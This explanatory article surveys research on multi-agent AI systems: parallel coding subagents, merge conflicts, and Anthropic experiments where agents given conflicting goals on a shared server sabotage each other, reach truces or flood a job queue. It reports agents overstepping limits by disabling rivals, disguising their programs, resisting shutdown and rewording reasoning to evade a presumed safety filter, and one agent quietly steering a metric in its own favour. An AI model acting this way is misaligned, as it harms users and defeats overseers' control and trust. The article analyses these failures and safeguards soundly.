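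Identical copies can still contain code that doesn't work. For instance, two agents may define the same variable, and the CRDT keeps both definitions. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of all runs had such conflicts. The paper also gives rates of 20 per cent for simple tasks and 80 per cent for complex ones, which can't average to between 5 and 10, so the true rate is unclear.

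*S-Bus* explains that automatic merging suits information that agents only add to, such as a log, but not conflicting decisions. If one agent chooses PostgreSQL as the database and another chooses DynamoDB, no merge can keep both, and one agent has to reconsider.

### One agent or many for a whole program

Whether parallel agents are worth their cost on a larger project depends on how well the project divides into separate parts. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with one that could hand work to parallel subagents, with both building complete programs or libraries. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For comparison, two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average.

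On one set of tasks, the tests checked each module of a library separately. After five minutes, the version with subagents passed 47 per cent of the tests and the single agent passed 17 per cent, but by the end the scores were 71 and 68 per cent. On another set, the tests ran the whole program, so none could pass until an agent had connected the parts, and using subagents gave no early lead. The compiler project had shown the same difference between many separate tests and one large kernel.

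Subagents helped more on hard tasks, partly because they checked more of the program. On a database tool called atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 per cent of the tests as a single agent and 77 per cent with subagents. A single agent told to examine the original program thoroughly before starting passed 75 per cent. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88 per cent by itself, and subagents added only two points.

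In longer runs, agents often broke working features by changing code that every input passes through. In one project to build a Solidity compiler, the main agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, added a check that rejected any text followed by a line break. Every import line in Solidity has one. The agent then ran 27 tests but didn't notice the problem, because they all used single-line programs.

Dividing the work can also leave a necessary piece unassigned. In one run, the main agent wrote the core of a Lua interpreter and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent had the task of providing it. A version written by a single agent passed 76 tests that this one failed, and the missing access accounted for 69 of them.

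## Agents given incompatible goals on one server

The agents that built the compiler and the browser often collided, but they were all working toward the same result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with agents whose instructions contradicted one another. The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had administrator rights on a fourth machine, which ran an application's Python backend. One agent had to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go, and the third to TypeScript. At the start, none of them knew the others existed.

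The researchers ran this experiment 120 times with each of six models and watched each run for up to four hours.

### From replaced work to sabotage

An agent would deploy its new version and later find that it had stopped or been replaced. It then restored its own, which looked like interference to the other two. All six models soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own versions and sabotage the others', using more aggressive methods as the conflict continued. Agents shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's access and disguised what their own programs were doing.

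In one run, Mythos Preview considered taking away the other agents' access. In its reasoning, it described this as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless series of replacements that would make the server unusable.

The agents were wrong to assume hostility, but an agent whose work disappears can't tell from that alone whether the cause is a fault, an attacker or a colleague with different instructions. The agents' ability to work around obstacles, which is useful when a file has moved, made this conflict worse. A Kubernetes controller in the same position would keep restoring its own value, but it could not devise a way to disable the other controller.

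Some agents worked out that the others simply had conflicting instructions. They had no separate channel for messages, so they wrote to each other in commit messages and text files. In many of these runs, they apologised, removed their hostile programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

### Four outcomes

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups:

| Outcome | What it means | Whose request survives |
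|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out | The winner's |
| Passivity | All agents but one refuse to continue | The remaining agent's |
| Truce | All agents agree on a way to end the conflict | Depends on the agreement |
| Not settled | The conflict is still going on after four hours | Nobody's, for certain |

With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98 per cent) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage* quotes a Business Insider report that about 60 per cent ended by force. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

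More capable models did not always have a higher share of truces. Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share, ahead of Mythos Preview, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic warns that a model that is better at carrying out tasks may also resort to force sooner.

Anthropic's count of truces includes some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which one agent first locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. All 120 runs used the same scenario, so they give a fairly precise figure for that scenario but provide little evidence about other conflicts.

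### No state that all three leave alone

Let R be the set of states in which the Rust agent has nothing left to do, and let G and T be the corresponding sets for the Go and TypeScript agents. Each agent, working alone, could reach its own set and stop. A fixed point for all three would have to be in R, G and T at once, and no such state exists if only one version can be in service.

Agents with incompatible goals have the same problem as two controllers that set one field to different values, and better tools or more time can't solve it. Agents can end the conflict by forcing others out or by standing aside, until only one goal is being pursued. In a truce, either some agents give up their goals or a human chooses between the goals.

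The version that remains may be stable without being the right one. When agents use force, the result depends on which agent locked out the others first, regardless of which language suits the project.

The contradiction is also harder to find than the one in the self-driving car task, where a single model had to meet both limits. Here each instruction makes sense by itself, so an agent can't find the conflict by rereading its own instruction. A harness that starts all three agents could compare their instructions first. If three people start the agents separately, the server would need something like field ownership. It could record which agent controls the running program and reject changes from anyone else with a message naming the owner. The second agent would then learn about the conflict before overwriting anything.

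This works only if the agents can't override the record, but agents with administrator rights could. One commenter on Slashdot asked why anyone would give a coding agent such rights. Another, responding to a similar point, said that common coding agents come with almost no restrictions because restrictions are inconvenient.

Goals can also conflict only in part. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives an invented example of a retailer with two agents. One tries to keep every product in stock, and the other tries to minimise the money tied up in unsold goods:

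1. The first agent orders enough for three months.
2. The second delays the orders.
3. The first marks every order as critical.
4. The second requires approval for orders above $10,000.
5. The first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

The company loses its bulk discounts and has too much of some products and too little of others. Unlike the migration conflict, this one has a reasonable compromise, since a manager could decide how much stock is worth paying for. But neither agent's target includes that trade-off, so neither has a reason to stop at that amount.

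### Whether a truce serves the users

A truce stops the damage, which matters a great deal on a server that other people depend on. If the agents also stop pursuing their goals, clean up and ask a human to decide, all three requests remain open and the users have lost only time.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed among themselves to compare the three versions' performance and keep the one that did best. The Rust agent had reasoned that it would probably win, and it looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral. Its reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted that they had lost and gave up the migrations their users had requested.

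*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded. Nobody had asked the users whether performance should decide which version ran, which is a better reason for this verdict than the fact that two users lost. The losses alone are not sufficient, because at least two users had to lose if the server could run only one version. One of the users might have chosen TypeScript because the rest of the team can maintain it. The agents could not know how much that mattered, and the agent that proposed the contest had an interest in the result.

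The contest could still have been useful if the agents had left the Python version running and sent the results to the three users. Asking users first may delay work that starts at night until morning. When a choice is easy to reverse, it may be better to let the agents decide and report what they did, but switching a whole program to another language is rarely easy to reverse.

The 98 per cent figure covers both kinds of truce, and Anthropic doesn't give the share of each. It therefore doesn't measure how often the users got a good result.

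Training models to give way more readily also carries a risk. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation who had no part in the experiment, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents that easily drop their own task for a group's plan are easier to draw into collusion. But agents trained to resist exploitation by others may hold on to their goals too firmly, even when humans try to correct them.

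The commentary recommends setting rules, outside the agents' control, for who may change a goal, stop the work and accept the result. In this conflict, the harness could apply a simple stopping rule by recording which account deployed each version and stopping all the agents once that account had changed, say, three times. Comparing hashes of the versions would be less reliable, because an agent may make small changes each time it restores its own version.

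### Thirty copies and one branch name

Copies of a model can interfere with each other even when their goals are compatible, because they tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of changes in a code repository) named "mvp-game-loop".

Thirty agents form 435 pairs, and in 153 of them both agents chose that same name. If each agent had picked at random from 1,000 equally likely names, the expected number of matching pairs would be 435 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.4.

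Copies with the same instructions and the same view of the state are equally likely to take any given action, so when one action is far more likely than the rest, most copies take it. Random sampling separates them only when several actions are about equally likely. Copies that collide may also react in the same way. For example, if every agent that finds a name taken adds "-2" to it, they collide again.

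Agents also made similar choices on larger tasks. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built either a compiler that can compile itself or a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents all betrayed one another at the same time.

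A mistake one agent makes is therefore likely to appear in many at once. For this reason, Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from another family. Anthropic expects real groups of agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Identical choices are especially harmful when agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They started background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

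It makes sense for each agent individually to send requests more often. Suppose ten agents each send one request a minute and the system picks requests at random, so each agent gets a tenth of the places. If one agent switches to 30 requests a second, it sends 1,800 of the 1,809 requests each minute and gets 99.5 per cent of the places. When the other nine do the same, each agent is back to a tenth, but the system has to handle 18,000 requests a minute instead of ten.

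The 117 accepted jobs don't show how much work the flood prevented, because the system may not have had room for many more. Almost all the requests were still wasted, which makes this a case of thrashing.

Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but adds that whether this works would depend on the model and its instructions. A limit that the system enforces, such as one request per agent per minute, doesn't depend on either.

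### Merge rates in teams of 10 to 80

The game experiment also tested how well larger teams share code. Teams of 10 to 80 agents used a forum and a shared repository to build a text-based fantasy web game in 12 hours. Agents proposed changes as pull requests, which someone had to merge into the program.

The share of pull requests merged fell as teams grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both closed few of them. Their agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, mainly because their agents rarely changed each other's files.

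Anthropic measures this by averaging the share of each file that other agents wrote across the files an agent worked on, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote more. If an agent wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another of the same length, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A few small edits to another agent's file therefore barely raise the score. Only Sonnet 5 combined a relatively high score with a high merge rate.

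A high merge rate doesn't mean the program is good. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players.

### Random delays and assigned roles

Two agents with the same rule and the same information can keep taking the same actions at the same time indefinitely unless something makes them different. In Dijkstra's ring, one machine follows a different rule from the rest. For agents, the difference can come from chance or from an assigned role.

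Suppose 30 agents are about to claim the same task, and each first waits a random whole number of seconds from 0 to 59. There is a 77 per cent chance that only one agent draws the lowest number. That agent can then claim the task, and the others will see the claim if it appears within a second. Without the delay, all 30 check at once and find the task free. The harness should draw the numbers, because identical agents asked to pick at random may well pick the same one.

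Delays would not have resolved the migration conflict, since they change only which agent goes first. They also do little for an overloaded queue if the agents keep sending as many requests.

The evidence on roles is mixed. In the game experiment, one version of the instructions listed which teams to form, and another made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. Neither made much difference. The commentary attributes this to the chief executive having a title but no power, for example to cancel work or control a budget. Cursor's planners, by contrast, decided which tasks the workers received.

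A fixed rule can break ties without discussion, but it may pick the wrong agent. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) studied agents that had to divide goals among themselves without talking, and recorded 8,511 conflicts across seven models. Nearly all were conflicts over a goal, and most involved two agents. Agreement varied greatly by model, though it exceeded 90 per cent for several. For every model, the work finished 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner on average when the agents judged who should give way than when a rule favoured the agent with the lowest number. But both Llama models did worse than a simple method without a language model. The agents in this study could switch to another goal, which the three migration agents could not do without disobeying their users.

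Assigned areas can also be too narrow. Anthropic had Mythos Preview look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Independent agents with assigned areas found 21 flaws, while 45 agents that chose their own targets and shared a forum found 266, using about four times as many tokens. Roughly half of the 266 were outside the assigned areas. Within those areas, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common.

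### Evidence from other tests and real use

Anthropic tested only its own models and built both the contradiction and the administrator rights into the migration experiment, so it can show how such a conflict develops but not how often one occurs. According to the commentary, Anthropic published neither a formal paper nor code. No outside group seems to have repeated the experiment.

Anthropic says that behaviour in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, but gives no details. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published two months earlier, describes a similar case from internal use. A faulty set-up sometimes started several Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems in the same folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call other services. Many shut down other agents in the folder and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly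 concluded that a safety filter was stopping their programs because of certain words in their reasoning, so they changed their vocabulary.

The mathematics case is in one way more worrying than the experiment, because the agents' goals were compatible. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) lists misaligned goals, competition for resources, partial information and unclear authority among the common causes of conflict between agents. Here, shared resources and partial information seem to have been enough to cause conflict. Separate folders would have prevented much of it. Anthropic found no other case of this kind in the internal traffic it monitored, so such cases appear to be very rare there.

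The broadest test so far, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, though Anthropic staff took part in the study. It simulated everyday tasks in which several users share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some stalled as teams grew.

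A designated leader and clear priorities helped when agents shared a budget. Blocking each agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more of the failed food orders than running them again did.
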